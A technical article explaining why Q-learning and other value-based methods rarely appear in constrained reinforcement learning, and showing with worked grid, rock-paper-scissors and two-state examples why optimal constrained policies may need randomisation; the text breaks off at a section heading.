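# Why Value-Based Methods Are Rarely Used in Constrained Reinforcement Learning, and How Randomised Policies Can Be Learned

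## Constrained decision problems and the two families of learning methods

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping some other quantity, such as damage to a robot or time spent near a hazard, below a limit.

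Both problems start from the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s.

### States, actions and values

An MDP has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.81 now.

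A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. Ding's (2026) dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, also allows policies that depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. In an ordinary MDP, using the history brings no gain, so most work considers only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state and apply the same rule at every step.

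Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$, regardless of $\pi$, and then follows $\pi$. The state value is therefore the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities: $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$.

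Murphy (2024), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these quantities with a corridor of three cells, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ from top to bottom, with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom exit and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down has a value of 1 in $s_3$, 0.9 in $s_2$ and 0.81 in $s_1$, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards.

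The best achievable action values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For moving down from $s_2$, this gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Once the agent has $Q^*$, it can act well by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state.

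The greedy policy is deterministic, which does not lower the value the agent can achieve in an unconstrained problem. If a policy randomises in a state, the value of that state is an average of action values. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action. If the agent makes this change in every state, following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as following the old one throughout. Each further step under the new policy never lowers the value, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so repeated improvement must stop, and it can stop only at a policy whose values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation.

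Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course, states the theorem that a single stationary deterministic policy attains the best possible value in all states simultaneously. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof that every finite MDP with a discount factor below one has a policy that is optimal wherever the agent starts. The agent never has to accept a worse outcome from one starting state to get a better one from another, because its actions in one state don't use up an allowance it needs elsewhere.

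When several actions in a state tie for the highest value, any of them is optimal. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) describes the full set of optimal deterministic policies as all the ways of picking one highest-valued action per state. Choosing randomly among tied actions is also optimal, but it doesn't increase the expected return.

### Learning the values

The Bellman equation involves the transition probabilities, which the agent usually does not have. Q-learning, the classic value-based method, gets round this by learning from individual steps. It keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and after each step it corrects one entry:

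$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\, y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state. The error is the gap between the old entry and the target, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that gap the correction closes.

Murphy works this through on the corridor, with every entry starting at zero and $\eta$ set to 1. In the first episode (one run from start to exit) the agent eventually steps down from $s_3$, leaves by the bottom exit and collects a reward of 1, so the entry for "down in $s_3$" becomes 1. In the second episode it steps down from $s_2$ to $s_3$. The reward for that step is 0 and the highest entry in the row for $s_3$ is 1, so the target after discounting is 0.9. The old entry for "down in $s_2$" is 0, so the error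 is 0.9 and the entry becomes 0.9. (With $\eta = 0.5$ it would become 0.45.) In the third episode the same calculation gives "down in $s_1$" a value of 0.81, so the effect of the reward has spread back up the corridor by one cell per episode.

The target uses the estimated value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. Q-learning can therefore learn about the greedy policy from data that another policy produced, including old logs. It needs data on every action, which the agent usually gets by acting at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and greedily otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, the agent takes the top-valued one 95% of the time. The designer sets this percentage by choosing $\epsilon$, so the agent does not learn it, and designers commonly shrink $\epsilon$ towards zero during training. If the agent keeps trying every action in every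 state and the learning rate falls suitably, the table converges to $Q^*$.

A table is impractical when the state is a video frame, so the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network that takes the image as input and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its prediction for a past step closer to the Q-learning target. This can be unstable because the target comes from the same network and shifts with every update. To stabilise training, DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which breaks up the correlation between neighbouring steps. It also computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network that it refreshes periodically. DQN became famous in 2015 for outperforming humans at various Atari games. Its many descendants, such as double DQN and Rainbow, improve the accuracy and speed of the value estimates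 but still choose the action with the highest estimated value.

### Learning the probabilities

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from learned values. For a problem with a few actions, the policy is typically a neural network whose last layer, the softmax, turns one score per action into positive probabilities. Scores of 0 and 1.1 become probabilities of about 25% and 75%. The agent draws its action from this distribution. After an episode, the simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes the network's parameters to make each action it took more probable in proportion to the total reward that followed.

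Those totals are noisy, because a good action can precede a run of bad luck. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second network, the critic, to estimate state values. If a step turns out better than the critic predicted, training raises the probability that the policy network (the actor) gives to the action, and if it turns out worse, training lowers it. An actor-critic method therefore learns values too, often with much the same kind of update as a value-based method, but it chooses actions using the actor's probabilities. Training can move one of these probabilities to 25% or 26% as the objective requires, whereas a greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value and has no probabilities to adjust.

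The boundary between the families is not sharp. DDPG, for example, trains an actor that outputs a single action, such as a motor's torque, instead of probabilities. Murphy classifies it as policy-based because it has an actor, but others classify it as value-based because the actor is trained only to find the action with the highest learned value.

### Adding a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ alongside the reward, and a limit $d_i$ for each. Starting states come from a fixed distribution $\mu$. The task is to find a policy that solves

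$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m$$

Some authors write the constraints as lower bounds instead of upper bounds. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, for example, requires several extra rewards to stay above given thresholds, which is equivalent after a change of sign. The starting distribution matters more in a CMDP than in an ordinary MDP, where one policy is best from every starting state. The post gives a two-state CMDP in which the best stationary policy depends on the probability of starting in each state.

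Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a small safety problem of this kind in *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent crosses a grid from a start cell to a goal cell, moving to a neighbouring cell at each step. The shortest route runs through a risky region. On average, the agent must reach the goal in at most 11 steps and spend at most 0.5 steps in the risky region. Cai and colleagues pose this as a feasibility problem, in which any policy that meets both limits is a solution. They note that one can also maximise a reward under constraints by adding a minimum reward as a further constraint and searching for the highest minimum that some policy can reach.

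A CMDP constrains an average over episodes, which is why the limit can be 0.5 even though each episode contains a whole number of risky steps. The agent meets this limit if every second episode includes one risky step and the others none, or if it spends 50 steps in the risky region once in a hundred episodes and stays out of it in the other 99. The expectation in the formula averages over every source of randomness: where the agent starts, how the environment responds and, if the policy is stochastic, which actions the agent draws.

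*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to state a safety constraint. Some are stricter than a limit on expected cost, such as the requirement that the total cost of an episode stay within the limit with probability one. The survey still ranks the expected-cost version among the most popular. That version is appealing partly because it is mathematically convenient. An expected total of costs has the same form as an expected total of rewards, so the two can be added together into a single value function.

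### The puzzle

Despite that close resemblance, researchers have mostly not applied Q-learning and DQN to constrained problems, according to Cai and colleagues. They write that value-based methods are well established in reinforcement learning generally but "rarely explored" under constraints, where the literature has traditionally concentrated on policy-based methods. They find this somewhat surprising, given how well value-based algorithms had performed on other tasks.

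They explain that a policy that satisfies the constraints may need to choose among several actions with specific probabilities. Policy-based methods typically search all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, while value-based methods typically search only deterministic policies and so may fail to find one that satisfies the constraints, even when a stochastic policy would.

This claim needs testing, and its two parts require different evidence. It is a mathematical question whether constraints require randomisation and whether learned values cannot provide it. Whether this is why researchers favoured policy gradients is a historical question, on which Cai and colleagues cite five examples of policy-based work but give no count of the literature. They were also proposing their own remedy, which gave them some reason to emphasise the obstacle.

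Value-based methods may also be rare in constrained reinforcement learning for other reasons. Murphy lists four drawbacks of these methods in general, and only one is that they learn deterministic policies. The other three are that they are awkward to use with continuous actions, they can diverge when a neural network replaces the table of values, and their training is only loosely tied to the return that the resulting policy earns. An engineer working on a robot arm with a limit on wear would therefore have reason to avoid DQN even if no constraint ever required a randomised policy.

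## Why the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise

Some constraints require a randomised policy, and the grid task of Cai and colleagues is a small example. Each move adds 1 to a step count, and each move inside the risky region also adds 1 to a risk count. An episode ends at the goal or after 500 steps. The task has no discounting, so a policy's expected totals are its average numbers of steps and risky steps. This pair is the policy's measurement vector.

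A policy that walks round the risky region reaches the goal in 12 steps and has the measurement vector (12, 0). A policy that cuts through the region takes 10 steps, one of them risky, and has the vector (10, 1). The limits are 11 steps and 0.5 risky steps, so the safe route is too slow and the short route is too risky.

No other deterministic policy meets both limits. A deterministic policy follows the same path in every episode, so it takes a whole number of risky steps. To stay within 0.5 it must avoid the risky region entirely, and the quickest path that does so takes 12 steps.

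Now let the agent take the short route with probability $w$ and the safe route otherwise. It averages $12 - 2w$ steps and $w$ risky steps. The step limit requires $w \ge 0.5$ and the risk limit requires $w \le 0.5$, so the agent must choose each route exactly half the time. Only one value of $w$ works because of the limits Cai and colleagues chose. With a limit of 11.2 steps, any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.5 would meet both limits.

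### The geometry of mixing

If we plot steps on one axis and risky steps on the other, each deterministic policy is a point. If an agent picks one of several policies at random at the start of each episode, its measurement vector is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of picking each. Mixing two policies can therefore produce any point on the line segment between them, and mixing more can produce any point in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all their points.

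The limits mark out a rectangle, from 0 to 11 steps and from 0 to 0.5 risky steps. A randomised policy can meet the limits if the hull overlaps the rectangle, but a deterministic policy can meet them only if one of the original points lies inside the rectangle.

In the grid task, the rectangle and the hull touch at a single point. This can be shown by scoring each path as its number of steps plus 2 for each risky step. The safe route scores 12 and the short route scores $10 + 2 = 12$. No path scores less, because a path without risky steps takes at least 12 steps, and any other path takes at least 10 steps and has at least one risky step. The average score of any policy is therefore at least 12. A policy that meets both limits has an average score of at most $11 + 2 \times 0.5 = 12$, so its average must be exactly 12. To achieve this, it must split its episodes evenly between 12-step safe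 paths and 10-step paths with one risky step.

If we drop the step limit, we can instead ask for the fastest policy that respects the risk limit:

| Limit on average risky steps | Fastest deterministic policy | Fastest randomised policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe route, 12 steps | the same |
| 0.25 | safe route, 12 steps | short route 25% of the time, 11.5 steps |
| 0.5 | safe route, 12 steps | short route 50% of the time, 11 steps |
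| 0.9 | safe route, 12 steps | short route 90% of the time, 10.2 steps |
| 1 or more | short route, 10 steps | the same |

In this example, a deterministic policy can always meet the limit, but it may leave the whole allowance unused. At a limit of 0.9, the deterministic agent walks 1.8 steps further per episode than it needs to.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Another example from Cai and colleagues has a single state, in which an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who picks each action a third of the time. The agent must win with rock in at least 1/9 of all rounds, and likewise with paper and with scissors.

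Rock beats only scissors, which the opponent plays a third of the time. If the agent plays rock with probability $p$, the probability that it plays rock and wins is $p/3$. This is at least 1/9 only if $p$ is at least 1/3. The same holds for paper and scissors. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each must be exactly 1/3.

An agent that always plays rock wins with rock in a third of rounds, three times the required rate, but never wins with paper or scissors. Its measurement vector is (1/3, 0, 0). The vectors of the three deterministic policies are the corners of a triangle, and only the centre of that triangle, (1/9, 1/9, 1/9), meets the requirement.

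Cai and colleagues let the game run for a fixed number of rounds, so whether the agent needs randomness depends on what it can observe. In a three-round game, an agent that knew the round number could average 1/9 for each move without randomness by playing rock, then paper, then scissors. An agent that cannot tell the rounds apart could not do this. Similarly, an agent on the grid that remembered its last route could alternate between the two routes and meet the limits on average over many episodes. Randomness is needed when the policy has no such memory or clock.

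### Occupancy measures

To extend these examples to any CMDP, we need a way to describe a policy that makes rewards and costs easy to calculate. The occupancy measure does this. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The expected discounted reward is then

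$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

and each expected cost follows from the same formula with $c_i$ in place of $r$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected reward and incur the same expected costs, whatever the reward and cost functions are.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a proof that a CMDP never requires a policy more complicated than a stationary stochastic one. A policy could depend on the whole history, or pick a plan at random at the start and stick to it, but some stationary stochastic policy would always have the same occupancy measure. The post credits the result to Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on CMDPs.

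The proof starts with any policy $\pi$ and its occupancy measure $\nu$. Let $\nu(s) = \sum_a \nu(s,a)$ be the frequency with which $\pi$ visits state $s$. Define a new policy that takes each action in the same proportion as $\pi$ does overall:

$$\pi'(a|s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\nu(s)}$$

In states that $\pi$ never visits, $\pi'$ can do anything.

It isn't obvious that $\pi'$ has the same occupancy measure as $\pi$, because a change in how the agent acts can also change which states it reaches. But the visits to any state must balance. The agent is in state $s$ either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, so for every policy

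$$\nu(s) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \nu(s',a')\, P(s|s',a')$$

By the definition of $\pi'$, we can replace $\nu(s',a')$ with $\nu(s')\,\pi'(a'|s')$. This gives

$$\nu(s) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \nu(s')\, P_{\pi'}(s|s')$$

where $P_{\pi'}(s|s')$ is the probability that $\pi'$ takes the agent from $s'$ to $s$ in one step. The visit frequencies of $\pi'$ satisfy exactly the same equation, because it is the balance equation for $\pi'$.

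The equation has only one solution. If it had two, their difference would equal $\gamma$ times that difference after one transition. A transition can move the difference from one state to another but cannot increase its total size. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the difference must be zero. The two policies therefore visit each state as often as each other, and because they take the actions there in the same proportions, their occupancy measures are the same.

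### The linear programme

Instead of searching over policies, we can now search over occupancy measures. The CMDP becomes

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \nu(s',a')\,P(s|s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$$\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,K$$

where $K$ is the number of cost limits. The unknowns are the numbers $\nu(s,a)$. The objective and all the constraints are linear in them, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The formula for $\pi'$ then turns the solution into action probabilities. Like the Bellman equation, though, the programme involves the transition probabilities, so a learning agent usually can't solve it directly.

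*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example that can be solved by hand. In the right-hand state, the agent can only stay, which earns a reward of 1. In the left-hand state, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1. A second reward has the same values except that moving right earns $-1$, and its expected total must not fall below 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

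Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. Let $x$ be the frequency of staying on the left, $y$ the frequency of moving right and $z$ the frequency of staying on the right. The balance equations are $x + y = 0.75$ and $z = 0.25$. The agent maximises the reward $y + z$ subject to $z - y \ge 0$. The solution is $y = 0.25$, so $x = 0.5$. On the left, the agent should therefore move right with probability $0.25/0.75$, or one third.

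This policy earns 0.5. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint never moves right and earns 0.25. The gap is larger if the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51. The best policy then moves right about 96% of the time and earns 0.98, whereas the deterministic policy earns 0.49. Without the constraint, the reward could range from 0.49 to 1, so requiring a deterministic policy loses almost all of that range.

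The example also shows why the best probabilities depend on where the agent starts. Each start on the right creates slack in the constraint on the second reward, which the agent can use by moving right when it starts on the left. The more often it starts on the right, the more often it can move right from the left without violating the constraint.

### How much randomisation is enough

Optimal policies under constraints need little randomisation, which follows from a standard fact about linear programmes. The feasible set here is bounded because the frequencies add up to 1, so at least one optimal solution lies at a corner of the set. A corner solution, called a basic solution, has no more non-zero unknowns than the programme has constraints, not counting the requirements that unknowns be non-negative.

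The programme has one balance equation per state and $K$ cost limits. An optimal basic solution therefore has at most $|S| + K$ non-zero entries, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Every state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero entry, since the agent has to do something there. If the agent visits every state, that accounts for $|S|$ entries and leaves at most $K$ for additional actions. (If it never visits some state, that state's balance equation contains only zeros and drops out of the count, so the bound still holds.)

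Some optimal policy therefore needs at most $K$ extra actions beyond the one per state that a deterministic policy uses. It might randomise between two actions in each of $K$ states, or among $K+1$ actions in a single state. The two-state example has one constraint and needs one extra action, while rock, paper, scissors has three constraints and needs two extra actions. With no constraints there are no extra actions, which gives the familiar result that an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

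A limit that the policy doesn't fully use allows no extra action either. To write the limit, which is an inequality, as an equation, we add an unknown for the unused part. If that unknown is above zero, it takes up one of the non-zero entries that an action could otherwise use.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved the result for a single constraint using a different method. They were interested in computer and communication networks, which process so many jobs so quickly that the long-run average matters more than a discounted total. Their model has finitely many states and assumes that the agent can always return to one particular state under any deterministic policy.

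Beutler and Ross look for two deterministic policies, one with an average cost slightly above the limit and one with an average cost below it, that are equally good when cost, scaled by a multiplier, is subtracted from reward. At every step, the agent tosses a biased coin to decide which of the two policies to follow. As the bias shifts from one policy to the other, the average cost changes continuously from below the limit to above it, so some bias meets the limit exactly, and the resulting policy is optimal. In a note added in proof, they report a stronger result, that the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, and between only two actions there.

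Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended the bound to $K$ constraints on long-run averages, proving that the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) generalised this to countably infinite state spaces. For discounted rewards, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, found that randomisation needs to add at most $K$ actions, again with countably many states.

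The bound limits the number of entries in the policy, but not how often the agent randomises. A robot with a million states and one constraint may need to randomise in only one state, but it must do so every time it returns to that state. As Feinberg and Shwartz point out, a stationary policy may therefore randomise infinitely often over time. They also prove that some optimal policy avoids this. It changes its rule from step to step for a while, uses at most $K$ extra actions in total over those steps, and then follows a fixed deterministic policy for ever.

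Because the optimal policy randomises in only a few states, a value-based method can represent nearly all of it. But a learning method still has to find those states and learn the correct action probabilities in them.

### One draw per episode or one per step

An agent with a stochastic policy draws a new action each time it reaches a state. An agent with a mixed policy draws a whole policy at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Beutler and Ross use "mixed policy" for a policy that randomises at each step, whereas Cai and colleagues use it for a single draw per episode.

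On the grid, the agent can toss a fair coin at the start of each episode or when it reaches the cell where the two routes part. It passes that cell once per episode, so both methods produce the same paths with the same probabilities.

In general, stochastic and mixed policies can produce the same expected totals but not the same behaviour. For any mixed policy, the formula for $\pi'$ gives a stochastic policy with the same occupancy measure. For the other direction, *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) uses the fact that the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon, whose corners belong to the deterministic policies. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so every stochastic policy has the same occupancy measure as some mixture of deterministic policies.

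With $K$ constraints, a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies is optimal. Denardo and colleagues add that one can order these policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. The policies in the mixture may therefore be nearly identical, but an agent that stores each one separately still needs memory for all of them.

Some problems do need all $K+1$ policies. Cai and colleagues prove this with a one-step problem that has $m$ measurements and $m+1$ actions. Each of the first $m$ actions adds 1 to its own measurement, and the last action adds nothing. Every measurement must equal exactly $1/(2m)$. Each of the first $m$ actions must then have probability $1/(2m)$, which adds up to one half, and the last action must have the other half. With two measurements, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Every action has a nonzero probability, so a mixture of deterministic policies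 must contain one for each action.

Suppose a robot stands next to a hot pipe and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends there. At each step it can stay, or leave and end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted cost is 1 if it leaves at once, $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ if it always stays, and $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.82, if it tosses a fair coin at each step to decide.

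A mixed policy can match that last figure by choosing "always stay" in one episode out of 11 and "leave at once" in the other ten, since $(10 \times 1 + 1 \times 10)/11 \approx 1.82$. The two randomised policies have the same occupancy measure, so a limit on expected cost does not distinguish between them. But the robot with the coin leaves within ten steps in 99.9% of episodes, whereas the robot with the mixed policy stays forever in one episode out of 11.

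The example also shows that a mixture's weight and a per-step probability are not interchangeable. A 50% chance of staying at each step corresponds to a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of always staying. If an engineer used 1/11 as the probability of staying at each step, the expected cost would be about 1.09 instead of 1.82. Beutler and Ross warn of a similar mistake in a footnote: tossing a coin between two policies at every step does not necessarily average their long-run frequencies in the proportions of the coin.

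### When a deterministic policy is enough

Randomisation is unnecessary when the constraint does not bind, meaning that the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it. On the grid, this happens once the risk limit reaches 1, because the agent can then take the short route every time. In the two-state example, it happens when the agent starts on the left at most half the time.

A deterministic policy can also be optimal when the limit falls exactly on a corner. This happens on the grid when the risk limit is 0, because the safe route has a risk of exactly 0. In any finite discounted problem with a single constraint, a deterministic policy is optimal when the limit equals the lowest achievable cost. The lowest-cost occupancy measures form a face of the polytope, and the corners of that face are also corners of the polytope, so a deterministic policy achieves the highest reward among them.

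Apart from these cases, a problem with one constraint always needs randomisation. Suppose every policy that is optimal without the limit breaks it. Then the expected cost of an optimal policy under the limit must equal the limit. If it were lower, the agent could switch to one of the policies that break the limit in a small share of episodes, earning more reward while keeping the overall expected cost within the limit. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so their expected costs take finitely many values. If the limit is not one of those values, no deterministic policy can be optimal.

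We cannot tell from that argument how much reward a deterministic policy would lose. A problem with ten states and four actions already has about a million deterministic policies, and one of them may come very close to the limit while collecting nearly as much reward as the best randomised policy. Finding it can be computationally hard. Beutler and Ross also announced that a deterministic policy is guaranteed to be optimal under extra assumptions that hold in realistic models of queueing networks.

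AlSaqabi (2026), in *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors*, indicates how large the loss can be in an applied problem. Roadside radio units in Kuwait City save energy by sleeping when traffic is light, but a sleeping unit answers 7% of arriving vehicles too late. At most 1% of all answers may be late, so at most a seventh of vehicles may arrive while a unit is asleep. The usual method of penalising late answers finds only corner policies, which can leave most of this allowance unused. As a result, the estimated energy savings varied by roughly 14 percentage points depending on how finely the model divided up its states. AlSaqabi then adjusted the deterministic schedules to reach the limit, which cut the variation to under 1.7 points without any randomisation.

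## Why learned values do not supply the right probabilities

A problem with one cost limit has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, so a small change to Q-learning might seem enough to solve it. The natural change is to penalise cost. The designer chooses a suitable $\lambda$, subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for every unit of cost, and runs Q-learning as usual. The penalty $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and combining reward and cost into one number this way is a form of scalarisation.

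### The tempting argument

The argument for this approach goes as follows:

1. A best multiplier, $\lambda^*$, exists.
2. Fixing $\lambda^*$ turns the CMDP into an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda^* c$.
3. Q-learning solves ordinary MDPs.
4. Therefore Q-learning solves the CMDP.

To see where $\lambda^*$ comes from, let $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward and cost, and let $d$ be the limit. The Lagrangian combines them:

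$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Suppose an adversary sets $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the adversary can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy respects the limit, the adversary can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $V_r(\pi)$. A policy that maximises $L$ against this adversary is therefore optimal for the CMDP.

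If the order is reversed, $\lambda$ comes first and the agent picks the best policy for it, which gives a total of $D(\lambda)$. $D(\lambda)$ is never below the constrained optimum, because the agent could always pick the optimal constrained policy, for which the bracket is zero or negative. The best multiplier $\lambda^*$ minimises $D(\lambda)$.

If some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, $D(\lambda^*)$ equals the constrained optimum exactly. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, state this result together with a bound on the multiplier. If a policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the limit by a margin $\xi$, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal constrained policy, then

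$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

The bound holds because the combined total for $\bar\pi$ cannot exceed the maximum over all policies. At $\lambda^*$ that maximum is $V_r(\pi^*)$, and the total for $\bar\pi$ is at least $V_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$, so $V_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi \le V_r(\pi^*)$.

So $\lambda^*$ exists under a mild condition. Fixing it gives an ordinary MDP, since $\lambda^* d$ is a constant and $r - \lambda^* c$ depends only on the state and action. Tabular Q-learning converges to the values of that MDP. The greedy policy therefore maximises $L(\pi, \lambda^*)$, and so does the optimal constrained policy. But many other policies can maximise it too, so this does not show that the greedy policy solves the constrained problem.

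De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, prove that the optimal constrained policy is greedy for the combined values, meaning that every action it uses has the highest value in its state. They later remark that policies which are greedy for these values solve the constrained problem. This is the converse of the theorem, which does not establish it, and the converse is false in general. They also warn that their value-based algorithm produces a deterministic policy when the constrained optimum may be stochastic, and they advise using an actor-critic method unless one knows that a deterministic policy can be optimal.

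In his 2020 post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy" and refutes it. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every policy that is optimal for the combined reward also solved the CMDP, every CMDP would have a deterministic solution. However, some CMDPs have only randomised solutions.

### Pricing the risky region

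In the grid task of Cai and colleagues, suppose the agent must reach the goal in as few steps as possible, with at most 0.5 risky steps on average. The safe route takes 12 steps, and the short route takes 10, one of them risky. If the multiplier adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each risky step, the safe route has a total of 12 and the short route has a total of $10 + \lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Cost of short route | Cost of safe route | Greedy choice | Average risky steps |
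|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | short | 1 |
| 1.9 | 11.9 | 12 | short | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | either | 1 or 0 |
| 2.1 | 12.1 | 12 | safe | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | safe | 0 |

Below $\lambda = 2$, the agent takes twice the risk it is allowed. Above 2, it avoids the region completely and takes 12 steps, although splitting its episodes evenly between the routes would average 11 steps. An engineer tuning $\lambda$ by hand would see the risk jump from 1 to 0, and no setting would hold it at 0.5.

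The best multiplier is 2. Because the agent is minimising steps here, the signs reverse and $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier that makes $D(\lambda)$ largest, where

$$D(\lambda) = \min(12,\; 10 + \lambda) - 0.5\lambda$$

This rises from 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to 11 at $\lambda = 2$ and then falls. The peak equals the average number of steps the best policy takes. The safe route has a margin of 0.5 and takes one step more than the optimum, so the bound on the multiplier is $\lambda^* \le 1/0.5 = 2$, which is also exact. Scalarisation therefore gives the right multiplier and the right optimal value, but not the policy.

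If the agent takes the short route with probability $w$, its combined cost at $\lambda = 2$ is

$$12(1-w) + (10+2)w = 12$$

for every $w$. The policy with $w = 0.5$ is one of infinitely many that tie for the lowest combined cost, and they include both deterministic routes.

The action values at $\lambda^*$ contain no information about $w$. The agent should take the short route 25% of the time when the limit is 0.25 and 90% of the time when it is 0.9. Yet $\lambda^*$ is 2 for every limit between 0 and 1, so the action values are the same for all these limits, and no rule that uses only those values can produce both probabilities. Splitting ties evenly, as a softmax over the values also would, is right for a limit of 0.5 but doubles the permitted risk when the limit is 0.25.

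Acting greedily can miss even a deterministic policy that would do well, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Suppose the floor is slippery and a third policy averages 11.6 steps and 0.4 risky steps. It meets the limit and is faster than the safe route. Its weighted total, $11.6 + 0.4\lambda$, is higher than the safe route's if $\lambda$ is above 1 and higher than the short route's if $\lambda$ is below about 2.67. At every $\lambda$, one of the other two routes has a lower total, so the greedy policy is never the third one.

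Scalarisation does work when the limit is close to the highest or lowest achievable value. *ReLOAD* (2023) notes that one of the rewards then dominates, and the solution closely matches the best policy for that reward alone. On the grid, a limit of 0 makes the safe route optimal, and any $\lambda$ above 2 selects it without a tie. With a limit of 0.05, the safe route is still nearly optimal. It takes 12 steps, while the optimal policy averages 11.9.

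### A game against the multiplier

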